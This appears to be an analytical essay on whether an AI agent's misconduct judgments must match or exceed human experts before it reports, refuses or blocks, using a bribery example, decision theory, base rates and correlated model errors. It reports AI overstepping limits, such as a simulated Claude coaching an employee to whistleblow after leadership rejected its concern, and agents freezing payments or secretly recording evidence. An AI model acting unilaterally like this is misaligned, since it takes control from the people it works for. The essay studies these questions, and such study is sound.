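# Whether an AI's judgments of misconduct should match human experts or exceed them

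## The question: when may an AI act on its belief that someone is doing wrong?

AI agents are programs, built on large language models, that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email, file access and payment systems. Companies give them work that human employees used to do and that involves sensitive records, so an agent can come across signs of fraud, theft or corruption. Developers and researchers disagree about what it should do then. Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent that recognises wrongdoing as well as a human expert may do what the expert would do, or whether it must first judge better than the expert.

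Suppose a finance manager has an AI agent reconcile a machinery exporter's accounts by matching every bank payment to an invoice. The agent finds eleven payments, spread over seven months, to a small consultancy in a foreign port. The sums are round, the invoices list only "expediting services", and two or three days after each payment the port's customs office released a shipment it had been holding. Bribes passed through a middleman tend to look like this, but so would payments to a licensed customs broker who pays the port's published fast-track fee and adds a commission.

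A *principal* is a person or organisation whose instructions an AI acts on. This agent has three: the developer that trained the model, the exporter that deployed it and the manager who typed the request. Their interests can conflict. The exporter is partly a victim if the manager is paying bribes without the board's knowledge, but it is the wrongdoer if the board approved the payments. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, point out that an artificial agent, unlike an employee, has at least two masters. The producer can monitor and modify the agent's internal operation, while the user sees only its outward behaviour. Unlike an employer, a producer that dislikes an agent's reports can therefore alter the agent itself.

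If the agent concludes that the payments are bribes, it has made a *misconduct judgment*, which is a conclusion, based on evidence it sees while working, that someone is committing serious wrongdoing. Paying the lawful broker is a *benign look-alike*, which is innocent conduct that resembles misconduct to an observer who lacks context.

Sometimes the AI can easily find the missing context. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, a post proposing that AI companies give their internal AI systems reporting channels, describes such a case. An AI that monitors activity across a company notices that someone has changed a safety test to skip three of its cases, with the note "remove flaky tests" (flaky tests pass or fail erratically). This could be sabotage. The AI looks further and finds that two senior engineers approved the change, a ticket documents the flakiness, and better tests have replaced the old ones,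 so it doesn't file a report.

The exporter's agent may be unable to find the explanation. The broker's contract could be in the legal department's files, which the agent has no permission to open, and the explanation could have been given in a phone call that nobody wrote down. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this as the usual condition of an AI model, which can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

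### What the agent can do

The agent's mildest response is to ask the manager what the payments are for and whether there is a contract. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to lean towards asking before any potentially costly action when an instruction may be a mistake or its origin is unclear. An innocent manager can answer in a minute, but the question also warns a guilty one and gives them time to tamper with the files. For that reason, *AIs as Whistleblowers* would sometimes have the AI keep quiet. In one of its examples, a user has asked an AI over three sessions to leave a failed safety test out of an incident report, to soften a public document about dangerous model behaviour, and to prepare talking points for an outside audit that contradict the company's own data. The post would have the AI finish its current task, if it is legitimate,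 and record the evidence where reviewers can read it but the user cannot.

Refusing is a stronger response. The agent declines to mark the payments as reconciled and says why. This delays the work, but the manager can make the entries by hand, and the agent makes no accusation to anyone outside the conversation.

Flagging a concern sends information to someone outside the conversation. Under Agrawal and colleagues' definition, quoted by Slavkovik and colleagues, a language model starts whistleblowing when it tries to do this without the user's instruction or confirmation, whether it contacts the compliance department or the press. Slavkovik and colleagues also cite Jubb's definition of human whistleblowing, which requires disclosure to an external body and so would exclude a note to the compliance department. People arguing about "AI whistleblowing" may therefore have different acts in mind,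 so it is safer to name the act.

An *authorised channel* is a route for raising suspicions that the AI's developer or deployer has approved and that people review. For the exporter, it might be the compliance officer's inbox. Slavkovik and colleagues sketch a fuller version that runs from internal compliance to an independent auditor to a regulator. An agent starts with internal compliance and goes higher only when the matter is urgent or internal compliance has failed. The agent must also have had privileged access to the material, and its claim must be coherent and not contradicted by reliable evidence. A mistaken accusation of bribery against an honest broker would meet these conditions, because bribery is a coherent explanation of the exporter's ledger and nothing in the ledger contradicts it, so the investigation that follows would have to find the mistake.

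Once an AI reports misconduct outside the company, to an anti-corruption agency or a newspaper, the company can no longer withdraw the accusation. A regulator may be an approved recipient, but where no approved route exists, the AI would be choosing the recipient itself. Internal channels, however, work worst in the gravest cases. *AIs as Whistleblowers* notes that they can fail when the misconduct reaches too high in the organisation or has spread too widely. It also notes that outside reports can expose sensitive company information and, when they are unreliable, bring undeserved scrutiny on the company. The post leaves open what an AI should do if the internal channel is compromised and nobody has designated an outside one.

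The most drastic option is for the agent to block the principal, for example by freezing payments to the consultancy or revoking the manager's access to the accounts. When the agent asks a question or makes a report, a human decides whether to believe it before anything happens to the accused. A freeze takes effect before that decision, so if the broker was honest, the machinery sits in port while people work out what went wrong. OpenAI bars its models from taking such steps outside the scope of action the user has agreed to, even when a step appears to serve the user's interest.

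Human workplaces use a similar order. OpenAI encourages its staff to raise concerns through "normal, good-faith dialogue whenever possible", and its policy then covers reporting channels and external reporting.

### Two ways to be wrong

A *false report* is a report, or an override, directed at someone who did nothing wrong. A *missed report* occurs when the observer sees evidence of real misconduct and does not report it. If the agent reports the honest broker, it has made a false report. If it asks a corrupt manager about the payments, accepts a plausible answer and drops the matter, that is a missed report, even though it raised the matter with someone. An agent that never had access to the payments has not missed a report, even if the company paid bribes.

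The harm from each error depends on what the AI does and who else is monitoring. A false report wastes an afternoon if it goes to the compliance officer, but can end a career if it goes to the police. A missed report matters less if the auditors would have caught the payments in the spring anyway. *AIs as Whistleblowers* treats this as a key uncertainty, since AI reporting may not add much to the monitoring that AI companies already plan. False reports can also cause real misconduct to be missed. The post warns that AI systems may have less context than human employees and worse calibration, meaning that their confidence matches less well how often they are right. They could then produce so many false reports that reviewers overlook the sound ones.

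### What "a higher standard" can mean

People who want AI to meet a higher standard than humans may be asking for fewer false accusations and fewer missed cases of misconduct, more evidence before the AI acts, or a narrower set of permitted actions. These demands are easy to confuse, but a system can meet one without meeting the others.

In this invented example, 100 exporters have payments like the ones above. The payments are bribes at 20 of the exporters and lawful fees at the other 80. A competent forensic accountant and three AI agents each review all 100 sets of accounts.

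| | Bribery cases missed (of 20) | Lawful cases reported (of 80) | Evidence needed before acting | Gravest action allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 5 | 8 | Ledger and contract | Report outside |
| Sharp agent | 3 | 4 | Ledger alone | Report outside |
| Cautious agent | 14 | 1 | Ledger, contract and proof of where the money went | Report outside |
| Confined agent | 8 | 15 | Ledger and contract | Internal flag |

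The sharp agent makes fewer errors of both kinds than the accountant. But it writes to the authorities based on a ledger, without having seen a contract. Anyone who thinks an accusation of bribery needs supporting documents will object to that, even after seeing the agent's record. The cautious agent has the documents and almost never accuses an honest firm, but it misses 14 of the 20 bribery cases and makes 15 errors in total, compared with the accountant's 13. The confined agent is the least accurate of the four, with 23 errors, but its mistakes reach only a compliance officer.

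Requiring more evidence, then, mostly trades false reports for missed ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does, and decision theory has a formula for how confident one must be to act. Gathering evidence also has drawbacks. The AI in the flaky-tests example did well to investigate before reporting, but OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) asks employees who raise a concern not to conduct their own review or investigation, because doing so may compromise the company's. An employee there can therefore flag a concern internally without first building a case. An AI required to build one would be doing what its human colleagues are asked not to do, and its searches might alert the person it suspects.

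A developer can narrow what an AI may do however accurate its judgments are. The clearest example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which forbids models to adopt the aim of "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", such as by whistleblowing or vigilantism. The rule contains no accuracy test, so it applies however well a model judges. The main changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists for the August 2026 revision concern other matters, such as how models deal with teenagers and with false premises. OpenAI itself, however, monitors use automatically and, after human review, may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety.

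### Which human?

"As good as a human" is just as vague. The human might be the average employee, here a bookkeeper who has never seen a bribery case; a competent professional, such as the forensic accountant in the table; or the best expert in the field, such as an investigator who has spent twenty years on customs corruption. The standard might also be a panel of such experts who confer before deciding.

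Whether an AI is held to parity or to a higher standard can depend entirely on which human it is compared with. An agent that matches the investigator with twenty years' experience is far better than the bookkeeper, so people can describe the same performance either way. The *expert-human standard* usually compares the AI with a competent professional judging the same cases, but people can still disagree about what "the same" covers. Given only the ledger, the accountant might do no better than the agent. In her ordinary work, she can also call the broker, ask a colleague who handled the contract, and notice that the manager has started to avoid her. A comparison using the same files tests only judgment, whereas one under working conditions also tests access to information, so an agent could outperform her in one and not in the other.

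Researchers who test misconduct judgments need an answer key, and where no court has ruled, they may use the answers a panel of experts agreed on. No system can score higher than the panel on such a test, because every disagreement with the panel counts as the system's mistake.

Human whistleblowers are also an awkward standard for comparison, because they are the minority who saw something, felt sure enough and accepted the risk to their jobs. We can learn little from their record about how well employees in general would do if each had to judge every odd payment, which is closer to what an agent does. The standard may also change over time. *AIs as Whistleblowers* predicts that as AI takes over research work inside AI companies, employees may lose the close knowledge of operations that makes a good report possible. An AI could then match them more easily without having improved.

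### The main positions

Supporters of parity hold that an AI may act on its judgments of misconduct once they are as accurate as those of a competent human professional judging the same cases. *AIs as Whistleblowers* leans toward parity in aiming for AI whistleblowers to be "no worse than human ones", though it also recommends that companies act on AI reports as little as possible while the reports' reliability is unknown. Supporters of a higher standard hold that the AI must be more accurate than that professional before it may take the same action.

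Others hold that an AI may report or override people only if someone entitled to give it that power has done so, however good its judgment. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude took a concern to the leadership. A simulated version of Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern. Claude then helped an employee challenge what looked like a cover-up and coached her on whistleblowing. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, told the Bureau that this was "clearly an example of AI out of control" even if the motives were ethical. His objection would apply whether or not Claude was right about the cover-up.

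## Decision theory: how accurate a report must be, and what scale changes

Decision theory is the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. Its standard rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, which is calculated by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For misconduct, this rule gives a probability of guilt above which an observer should report. The losses, error rates and volumes in the worked examples are illustrative.

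### The threshold

Suppose the exporter's agent puts the probability that the payments are bribes at p. Let F be the harm a false report does and M the harm a missed report does, in the same unit, and let correct decisions cost nothing. A report does harm only if the exporter is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Silence does harm only if the exporter is guilty, so its expected cost is pM. Reporting is therefore the cheaper choice when (1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to

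p > F/(F + M).

If a missed report does four times as much harm as a false one (F = 1, M = 4), the threshold is 0.2. The agent should then report even when it thinks the payments are probably lawful. If a false report does nine times as much harm as a missed one (F = 9, M = 1), the threshold is 0.9.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* and apply it to a student who may drop out of college. They assign a loss of 100 to unnecessary academic support and a loss of 1,000 to failing to intervene before a dropout, so the college should step in once the probability of dropping out passes 9%.

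F is higher for a call to the police than for a note to the compliance officer. If the agent can flag the payments internally, M is also lower for the call, because M then covers only the harm that the police would prevent and the compliance officer would not. The reporting threshold for the same payments could therefore be 0.2 for an internal flag and 0.9 for a call to the police. An agent that puts the probability of bribery at 0.6 should flag the payments internally but not call the police.

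The formula also gives the value of gathering more evidence. Take F = 9, M = 1 and p = 0.5. Silence has an expected loss of 0.5 and a report has an expected loss of 4.5, so without more evidence the agent should stay silent. If the broker's contract would settle the matter for certain, reading it first would reduce the expected loss to zero. Reading it is therefore worthwhile if the delay, effort and risk of alerting the manager add up to at most 0.5 units.

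### The parity argument

No term in F/(F + M) stands for the reporter. If the forensic accountant and the agent both correctly put the probability of bribery at 0.6, and the same consequences would follow from a report by either, the formula gives them the same advice. This is the formal version of the case for parity. Anyone who wants a higher standard for the AI has to find a difference that changes the calculation:

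- *Costs.* A false report by an AI might do more harm than the accountant's, or a missed one less.
- *Case mix.* The AI might look at cases of which far fewer are guilty.
- *Calibration.* When the AI gives a probability of 0.6, fewer than 60% of such cases might be guilty.
- *Correlation.* Many copies of the AI might make the same mistake at once.

The formula doesn't quite support the expert-human standard either, because it compares reporting with silence, not with a human expert. Reporting does less harm than silence whenever the *share of reports that are right* (the fraction that concern genuine misconduct) is above F/(F + M). The example of the accountant and the three agents who reviewed 100 exporters, 20 of them paying bribes, shows how far this threshold can be from parity with a human expert.

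| | Share of reports that are right | Total harm if F = 1, M = 4 | Total harm if F = 9, M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 15 of 23 (65%) | 28 | 77 |
| Sharp agent | 17 of 21 (81%) | 16 | 39 |
| Cautious agent | 6 of 7 (86%) | 57 | 23 |
| Confined agent | 12 of 27 (44%) | 47 | 143 |
| Nobody reports | no reports | 80 | 20 |

When a missed report does more harm than a false one, even the confined agent, the least accurate of the four reviewers, does less harm by reporting than by staying silent. If no accountant is going to read these ledgers, it should report, even though it is much less accurate than one. When a false report does nine times as much harm as a missed one, all four reviewers do more harm by reporting than by staying silent, because none of them is right 90% of the time. In that case, neither the accountant nor an agent that matched her exactly should report.

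Matching an expert's accuracy is therefore a good test for deciding who should do a job that somebody will do anyway. It justifies a particular action only if the expert is accurate enough to meet the threshold for that action, and whether real experts are that accurate has to be checked against field records.

### Whether the stated probability can be relied on

Suppose an agent is so badly calibrated that when it puts the probability of guilt at 0.9, the person is guilty only 70% of the time. If it follows the 0.9 rule, it acts at a true probability of 0.7. Its developer could correct this by making it wait until its estimate reaches 0.98. The AI's stated threshold would then be higher than the accountant's, but the true probability required would still be 0.9 for both.

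An agent must also act on the probability it has estimated, and small models often don't. Yamin and colleagues gave six open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, 200 short cases from finance, medicine and other fields. They asked for a probability, then presented the same evidence with consequences attached and asked for a decision. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had given in the same response. The probabilities also shifted once consequences were attached. Contradictions fell to between 5% and 8% when three of the larger models reasoned step by step, and to below 2% on familiar kinds of problem after extra training on worked examples. Yamin and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which frontier models were imperfect but fairly coherent, so the problem is worst for companies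 that run small models on their own hardware.

An AI agent may not apply a threshold accurately even when its instructions state one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested when Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered a question and when it abstained. When the instructions stated a threshold, the model gave its own confidence too little weight. A rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold, which made the model moderately conservative. A manager who tells such an agent to report above 90% would get a different cut-off, probably a stricter one.

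In real work, nobody gives the agent F and M. Yamin and colleagues tested this situation by replacing one or both values with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The right response was to give a probability, name the missing value and make no decision. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified which values were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. The exporter's agent likewise can't learn from a ledger how many undetected bribes are as bad as one wrongful accusation. Somebody has to make that judgment before the agent can have a threshold, and if the agent makes it alone, it is setting policy for the company.

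### Base rates

The *base rate* is the share of all cases an observer sees that are misconduct. A low base rate can make an excellent observer nearly useless. Suppose an observer catches 90% of misconduct and clears 99% of innocent cases. Someone might bring it files that already look suspicious, of which one in five involves misconduct, or it might watch ordinary office tasks, of which one in 10,000 does.

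| | 1,000 pre-selected cases | 1,000,000 ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 200 | 100 |
| Guilty and reported | 180 | 90 |
| Innocent | 800 | 999,900 |
| Innocent and reported | 8 | 9,999 |
| Share of reports that are right | 96% | 0.9% |

The observer is equally skilled in both columns. In ordinary tasks, innocent people are so numerous that 1% of them far outnumber all the guilty.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that watches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson doubted that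 any detector could reach 1 in 100,000 and still catch at least half of the intrusions.

The observer of office tasks must meet a similar standard. It makes 90 true reports per million tasks, so for 90% of its reports to be right, it can make only ten false ones. It could then wrongly flag only about 1 innocent task in 100,000, a thousandfold improvement on its present 1 in 100, and showing that it had achieved this would take a very large number of test cases. If it caught all 100 cases of misconduct instead of 90 but still wrongly flagged 1 innocent task in 100, the share of its reports that are right would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

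This doesn't by itself justify a higher standard for AI, because the same problem applies to the accountant. If she read a million ordinary ledgers with the same error rates, over 99% of her accusations would be wrong too. But it does mean that a test score from one setting can't be carried over to another. If an agent matches the accountant on suspicious files, that doesn't show that it should report what it comes across while sorting email. The accountant's advantage is that someone usually picks out her cases beforehand. A developer can do the same for an agent by letting it make misconduct judgments only where there is independent reason for suspicion.

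The threshold formula already accounts for rare guilt, provided that p takes the base rate into account. An observer who knows that only 0.9% of its suspicions are correct should set p at 0.009 and keep quiet, since that is below both the 0.2 and 0.9 thresholds. But an observer who sees a striking pattern may forget how rare guilt is. People often make this mistake, and *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that GPT-4, a model long since superseded, made it about as often as they did. The paper also cites evidence that both humans and language models do better when they see counts of cases instead of percentages.

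An observer can also gather more evidence before it accuses anyone. A finding that turns up in 90% of guilty cases and 1% of innocent ones multiplies the odds of guilt by 90. If the probability of guilt starts at 1 in 10,000, one such finding raises it to 0.9%, a second to about 45% and a third to nearly 99%. These figures hold only if the findings are independent. The round sums in the exporter's ledger and the vague wording on the invoices may both result from one broker's sloppy bookkeeping, in which case the second finding adds little evidence to the first.

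### Ten million tasks a day

Suppose copies of this observer handle 10 million ordinary tasks a day, about 1,000 of which involve misconduct. The observer reports 900 of those and makes roughly 100,000 false reports. If each report takes half an hour to check, one reviewer gets through 16 in an eight-hour day and finds a genuine case about once every seven working days. Checking all the reports would take about 6,300 reviewers.

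Most of those reviewers would probably stop paying attention. Axelsson believed security staff would learn to ignore alarms if about half were false, even when there were few enough to investigate every one. He mentions the old advice to get past an ordinary alarm system during the day, when the staff are used to hearing it go off.

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled the same problem in banking. Governments require banks to report suspicious transactions and fine them for missing money laundering, but not for reporting lawful customers. F is therefore close to zero for the bank, and so is its threshold. If fines are high enough, the bank reports every transaction, which helps investigators no more than reporting none. Takáts notes that in the United States fines and reports had risen over the previous decade while prosecutions for money laundering fell, although estimates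 of the amount laundered were stable. He proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. A developer that penalised its model for missed reports but never for false ones would create the same incentive.

Reporting can increase without getting worse, though. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after the authorities inspected them. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. At least some banks seem to have been holding back useful reports.

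Defenders of parity reply that scale multiplies missed reports too. If the observer reports nothing, 1,000 cases of misconduct a day go unreported instead of 100. Reporting therefore prevents 900 missed reports but produces about 100,000 false ones, so it is worthwhile if M is more than 111 times F. That ratio is the same for any number of tasks, since the number multiplies both sides. The ratio isn't absurd if a false report takes up ten minutes of a clerk's time and a missed one lets a large fraud continue. So 100,000 false reports are not objectionable merely because the number is big.

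It works less well once reviewers run out of time. If they can read only 1,000 of the day's reports and choose them at random, they will find about nine of the 900 genuine cases. An employee's report that somebody would once have read now has a 1% chance of being read. Past that point, each extra false report also makes true ones less likely to be read, so F is larger for an AI that reports in bulk than for an accountant who reports twice in her career. This is a difference in consequences of the kind the parity argument requires. A company could reduce it without improving the AI's judgment, by keeping AI reports in a separate queue and reading those with the highest confidence first.

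Speaking up about misconduct can also seriously harm a person's reputation, finances and career, and *AIs as Whistleblowers* gives this as a reason to let AI systems report. The paper is right that fear of this harm silences people with good evidence, but the same fear must also deter people with weak evidence. An agent has no such deterrent, so it would probably send more weak reports than an equally skilled employee unless its developer restrained it in some other way.

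### What a stricter setting does

A stricter threshold reduces false accusations, but its critics argue that, unless the AI's skill also improves, it does so only by missing more real misconduct, as the cautious agent did. Axelsson explains that a detector that calls everything an intrusion catches every intruder but accuses everyone else too, while one that calls nothing an intrusion accuses no one and misses every intruder. Every setting in between gives up some detection for fewer false alarms.

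A stricter threshold for reporting produces fewer false reports but misses more misconduct. Suppose an observer gives every task a suspicion score, and the scores of tasks with and without misconduct form two bell curves of equal width. If the observer catches 90% of the tasks with misconduct and flags 1% of those without, raising its threshold until it flags only 1 in 100,000 of those without would reduce its catch rate to about 26%. On 10 million tasks, about 1,000 of them with misconduct, it would make about 260 true reports and 100 false ones.

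The stricter setting gives up about 640 true reports to avoid about 99,900 false ones, or roughly 155 false reports for each true one. With F = 1 and M = 4, total harm falls from about 100,400 to about 3,100, which is also less than the 4,000 that would result from never reporting. If a missed report does 200 times as much harm as a false one, the observer should keep its original setting. Strictness is therefore justified where misconduct is rare and a missed case does only moderate harm, even though it only trades one error for the other.

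Strictness alone also falls short of the 90% target. Only about 72% of the strict observer's reports are right, because it loses so many true ones. That would be accurate enough for an internal flag with a threshold of 0.2, but not for a call to the police with a threshold of 0.9. Only a more skilled observer or better evidence could close the gap without losing even more true reports.

### Errors that copies share

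The errors discussed so far have been independent. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that many copies of a model all make because they share a flaw.

Suppose 5,000 firms all use a lawful fast-track service like the one the honest broker sells. At each firm a different accountant reviews the payments, and each has an independent 1% chance of mistaking them for bribes. There will be about 50 false reports, and almost certainly between 30 and 70. If all 5,000 firms instead use the same AI model, and it has a 1% chance of having misunderstood this kind of service, there is a 99% chance of no false reports and a 1% chance of 5,000.

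The average is 50 either way. If 5,000 false reports do exactly 5,000 times the harm of one, the expected harm is also the same and gives no reason to prefer the accountants. The case for a higher standard therefore depends on harm growing faster than the number of reports, as it surely would for some actions. If 50 firms freeze payments to their brokers, the port is hardly affected, but if 5,000 do so on the same morning, goods pile up on the quay and honest brokers go out of business. The harm from internal flags might grow more slowly than their number, because compliance officers who compare notes would soon recognize 5,000 identical accusations as a single mistake and dismiss them together.

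A subtler harm arises if the recipients do not know that the accusations share a source. A prosecutor who hears from 40 independent accountants that the same broker is paying bribes has good reason to investigate. If the reports come from 40 copies of one model, they may be no better evidence than a single report, but to a prosecutor who doesn't know this, they will look like the conclusions of 40 separate firms.

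*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that such repetition can add little. When AI agents forecast the answers to 50 questions, the errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of 0.68 (0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones). Ten of these agents had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the usual formula for equally correlated errors, even an unlimited number would match no more than 1.5. A market of ten honest agents got 67.6% of its forecasts right, slightly below the 70.2% of a single agent working alone.

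Asking the same model again will not correct a misunderstanding of, say, customs brokerage. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates and split each model's error into a random part, which varies from one answer to the next, and a part specific to the question, which recurs every time. Averaging many answers removes only the random part.

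A second opinion from a different company's model helps less than one might hope. In the same study, the question-specific errors of different models had correlations of about 0.65, after limiting the influence of extreme values. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company. They were also more correlated between more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that improving accuracy will not eliminate the correlation.

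None of these experiments concerned misconduct, and how to interpret such figures is disputed. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can almost vanish when the analyst picks a different baseline for what independent models would do. A baseline might, for example, account for the fact that some questions mislead nearly everyone. The 5,000 accountants may not err independently either. If they all learned from one textbook that round payments to a port agent mean bribery, they too could make thousands of false reports together. The comparison therefore favors the humans, because it assumes that their errors are fully independent and takes the worst case for the AI, in which its errors are completely shared.

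We cannot rely on the market to supply variety either. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, noisier evaluators would. Each exporter has good reason to buy the most accurate agent available, but none bears the combined harm when all 5,000 agents are wrong at once.

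The best reply on behalf of AI is that a developer can find a shared flaw and fix it once. Suppose the fast-track payments recur every month, and every month a different 50 accountants wrongly report them. After a year they have made 600 false reports. If the shared model has the flaw, it makes 5,000 in the first month and none after the correction. The chance of the flaw is 1%, so the expected total for the year is 50. On these assumptions the shared model does far less harm on average, though far more if it has the flaw.

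The reply assumes that somebody notices the flaw, which is more likely with false reports than with missed misconduct. An accused broker protests and produces the contract. When the agent wrongly clears a corrupt payment, nobody complains, so 5,000 firms may go on paying the same kind of bribe for years. Fixing the flaw also doesn't help anyone already ruined by the first batch of false reports. A developer could limit that damage by releasing the agent to 50 firms before the other 4,950, and by not letting it freeze payments until people have checked its reports. With those precautions, the 1% chance of disaster becomes a 1% chance of about 50 false reports, no more than the accountants produce in an ordinary month.

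### Staged evidence

An error rate measured on ordinary cases doesn't account for people who try to cause errors. Anyone who learns what triggers a model's reports can produce those triggers deliberately. A rival who wants to ruin the honest broker could send invoices in round sums, describe the work as "expediting services", and date them two days before each shipment clears customs. *AIs as Whistleblowers* warns that bad actors could fabricate evidence to mislead the people who review reports, or use reporting channels to damage colleagues' careers.

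Staged evidence can make even a nearly perfect observer unreliable. Suppose an observer reviews 10 million tasks a day, 1,000 of which involve misconduct. It catches 90% of the misconduct and never misjudges a naturally occurring innocent case, so it makes 900 true reports a day and no false ones. Now suppose people also stage evidence against 1,000 innocent targets a day, and the observer wrongly reports 90% of them. That adds 900 false reports a day, and the share of reports that are correct falls from 100% to 50%. That share is still above the 0.2 threshold for a flag, but far below the 0.9 threshold for action. Tests on data without staged evidence would not have revealed this weakness.

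Forgers can deceive human accountants too, but a forger with access to the same model can practice in private. They can try one false invoice after another until the model reports one, then use it against a target at any firm that runs the model. With a human auditor, a failed attempt may expose the forger. A stricter reporting threshold gives limited protection because the forger can practice against that too, and a developer who blocks one forgery doesn't stop them from making another. Corrupt managers can use the same method to hide real bribes, adjusting them until the model doesn't report them.

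The best defence is evidence that the forger doesn't control, such as the port's record of who paid the fast-track fee, or a call to the broker on a number that didn't come from the invoice. The exporter's agent may lack permission to get either, but a compliance officer who receives its flag can get them before anyone is accused.

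## Field records: how accurate human experts are, and what the law asks of them

Compliance officers already deal with many accusations that investigators do not substantiate. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025 through hotlines, web forms and conversations with managers. NAVEX, which sells the software that records these reports, counts an allegation as substantiated if investigators find it at least partly correct. At the median organisation, investigators substantiated 44% of the allegations on which they reached a finding.

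That is a rough measure of how often people are right when they first accuse someone. Most of the people reporting are ordinary employees, so it describes the bookkeeper better than the forensic accountant. By the threshold formula, making a report with a 44% chance of being right does less harm than silence if a missed report is at least 1.3 times as harmful as a false one. That 44% would be above a threshold of 0.2 for an internal flag but far below a threshold of 0.9 for a call to the police.

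The rate depends on the accusation. Across all the reports in the database, investigators substantiated 74% of those about misused company assets, 46% of those about accounting and 40% of those about bribery and corruption. The accounting figure had been 61% a year earlier, and it's unlikely that employees became so much worse at spotting false accounts in twelve months. Rates vary even more between organisations, from 8% to 83% across the middle 80% of them, so a developer that promised to match "human reporters" could choose almost any target.

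An unsubstantiated report may also be true. If the manager did arrange the bribes by phone, a compliance officer who finds a plausible contract and no other records may well clear him. If investigators failed to confirm one in four true allegations and never confirmed a false one, 44 substantiated reports in 100 would mean about 59 were true. But NAVEX's count leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information, which makes reporters look more accurate than they are. If those were 20 of every 100 cases, investigators would have confirmed only about 35 of the 100.

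### Frauds that nobody reported

Hotline records omit suspicions that people never reported. Frauds discovered later give some idea of how much people miss. For *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asked its members to describe the largest insider fraud each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Among the 2,402 usable cases, the median fraud had run for 12 months before anyone detected it, and 5% had run for more than five years.

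Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, internal auditors 15% and external auditors about 2%. These are shares of the frauds that came to light, so the survey doesn't show how often auditors catch fraud in the accounts they examine. If 500 of 1,000 frauds eventually surfaced, internal auditors would have found 75 of them. Their catch rate would be 75% if they had examined the relevant accounts in only 100 of the 1,000 cases, but 7.5% if they had examined them in all 1,000.

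The ACFE survey gives a hint of how well external auditors detect fraud. In the Asia-Pacific region, 85% of the victim organisations had outside auditors check their financial statements, yet ACFE attributes 0% of the 143 cases there to an external audit. The figures for Latin America and the Caribbean are 88% and 0% of 108 cases. External auditors were thus almost never the first to detect the fraud. But an external audit tests whether the statements as a whole are materially accurate, and a theft of $104,000, the median loss in the survey, can be too small to affect that. The auditors may never have looked at the payments in question.

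ACFE also found that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. The examiners were describing people they already believed guilty, and the survey has no matching figure for honest staff, so this finding doesn't show that colleagues missed the obvious. If half of all honest employees also show such a sign, reporting everyone who does would produce mostly false reports.

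### Experts who have finished investigating

The same survey contains figures that make human judgment look much better. Organisations referred 54% of the cases to law enforcement. Of the referrals whose outcome the examiners knew, 72% ended in a conviction or a plea of guilty or no contest, 2% ended in an acquittal, and prosecutors declined another 14%. Counting only the convictions, pleas and acquittals, about 97% of cases ended in a conviction or plea.

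That figure certainly overstates examiners' accuracy. The survey accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible, so it would leave out a case where the examiner wrongly suspected a bookkeeper and then cleared her. Innocent people also sometimes plead guilty. Even so, one would expect a finished investigation to be much more accurate than a first report. At the median organisation in the NAVEX data, a case takes 28 days to close, and in that time an investigator can interview the people involved and obtain records that the reporter never saw.

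The standard "as accurate as a human expert" therefore means different things for different actions. An agent that notices odd payments while reconciling a ledger is like the employee who contacts the hotline. For freezing payments or writing to the police, the fair comparison is with an examiner at the end of an inquiry, who has done a month's work that the agent hasn't.

### How often professionals agree

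Fraud cases seldom get two independent verdicts, so content moderation, the work of deciding whether posts break a platform's rules, gives a better view of how often people who do the same job agree. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) describe two studies in which moderators of large Reddit forums reviewed the same comments. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments in one study and 13% of 134 in the other. Their judgments differed from what had actually happened to the comments 28% of the time in the first study and 26% in the second.

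If a comment either breaks the rule or doesn't, and two moderators disagree about it, one of them must be wrong. A disagreement rate of 23% therefore means that the moderators were wrong at least 11.5% of the time on average. They could have been wrong more often, because the disagreement rate doesn't include comments that both moderators got wrong.

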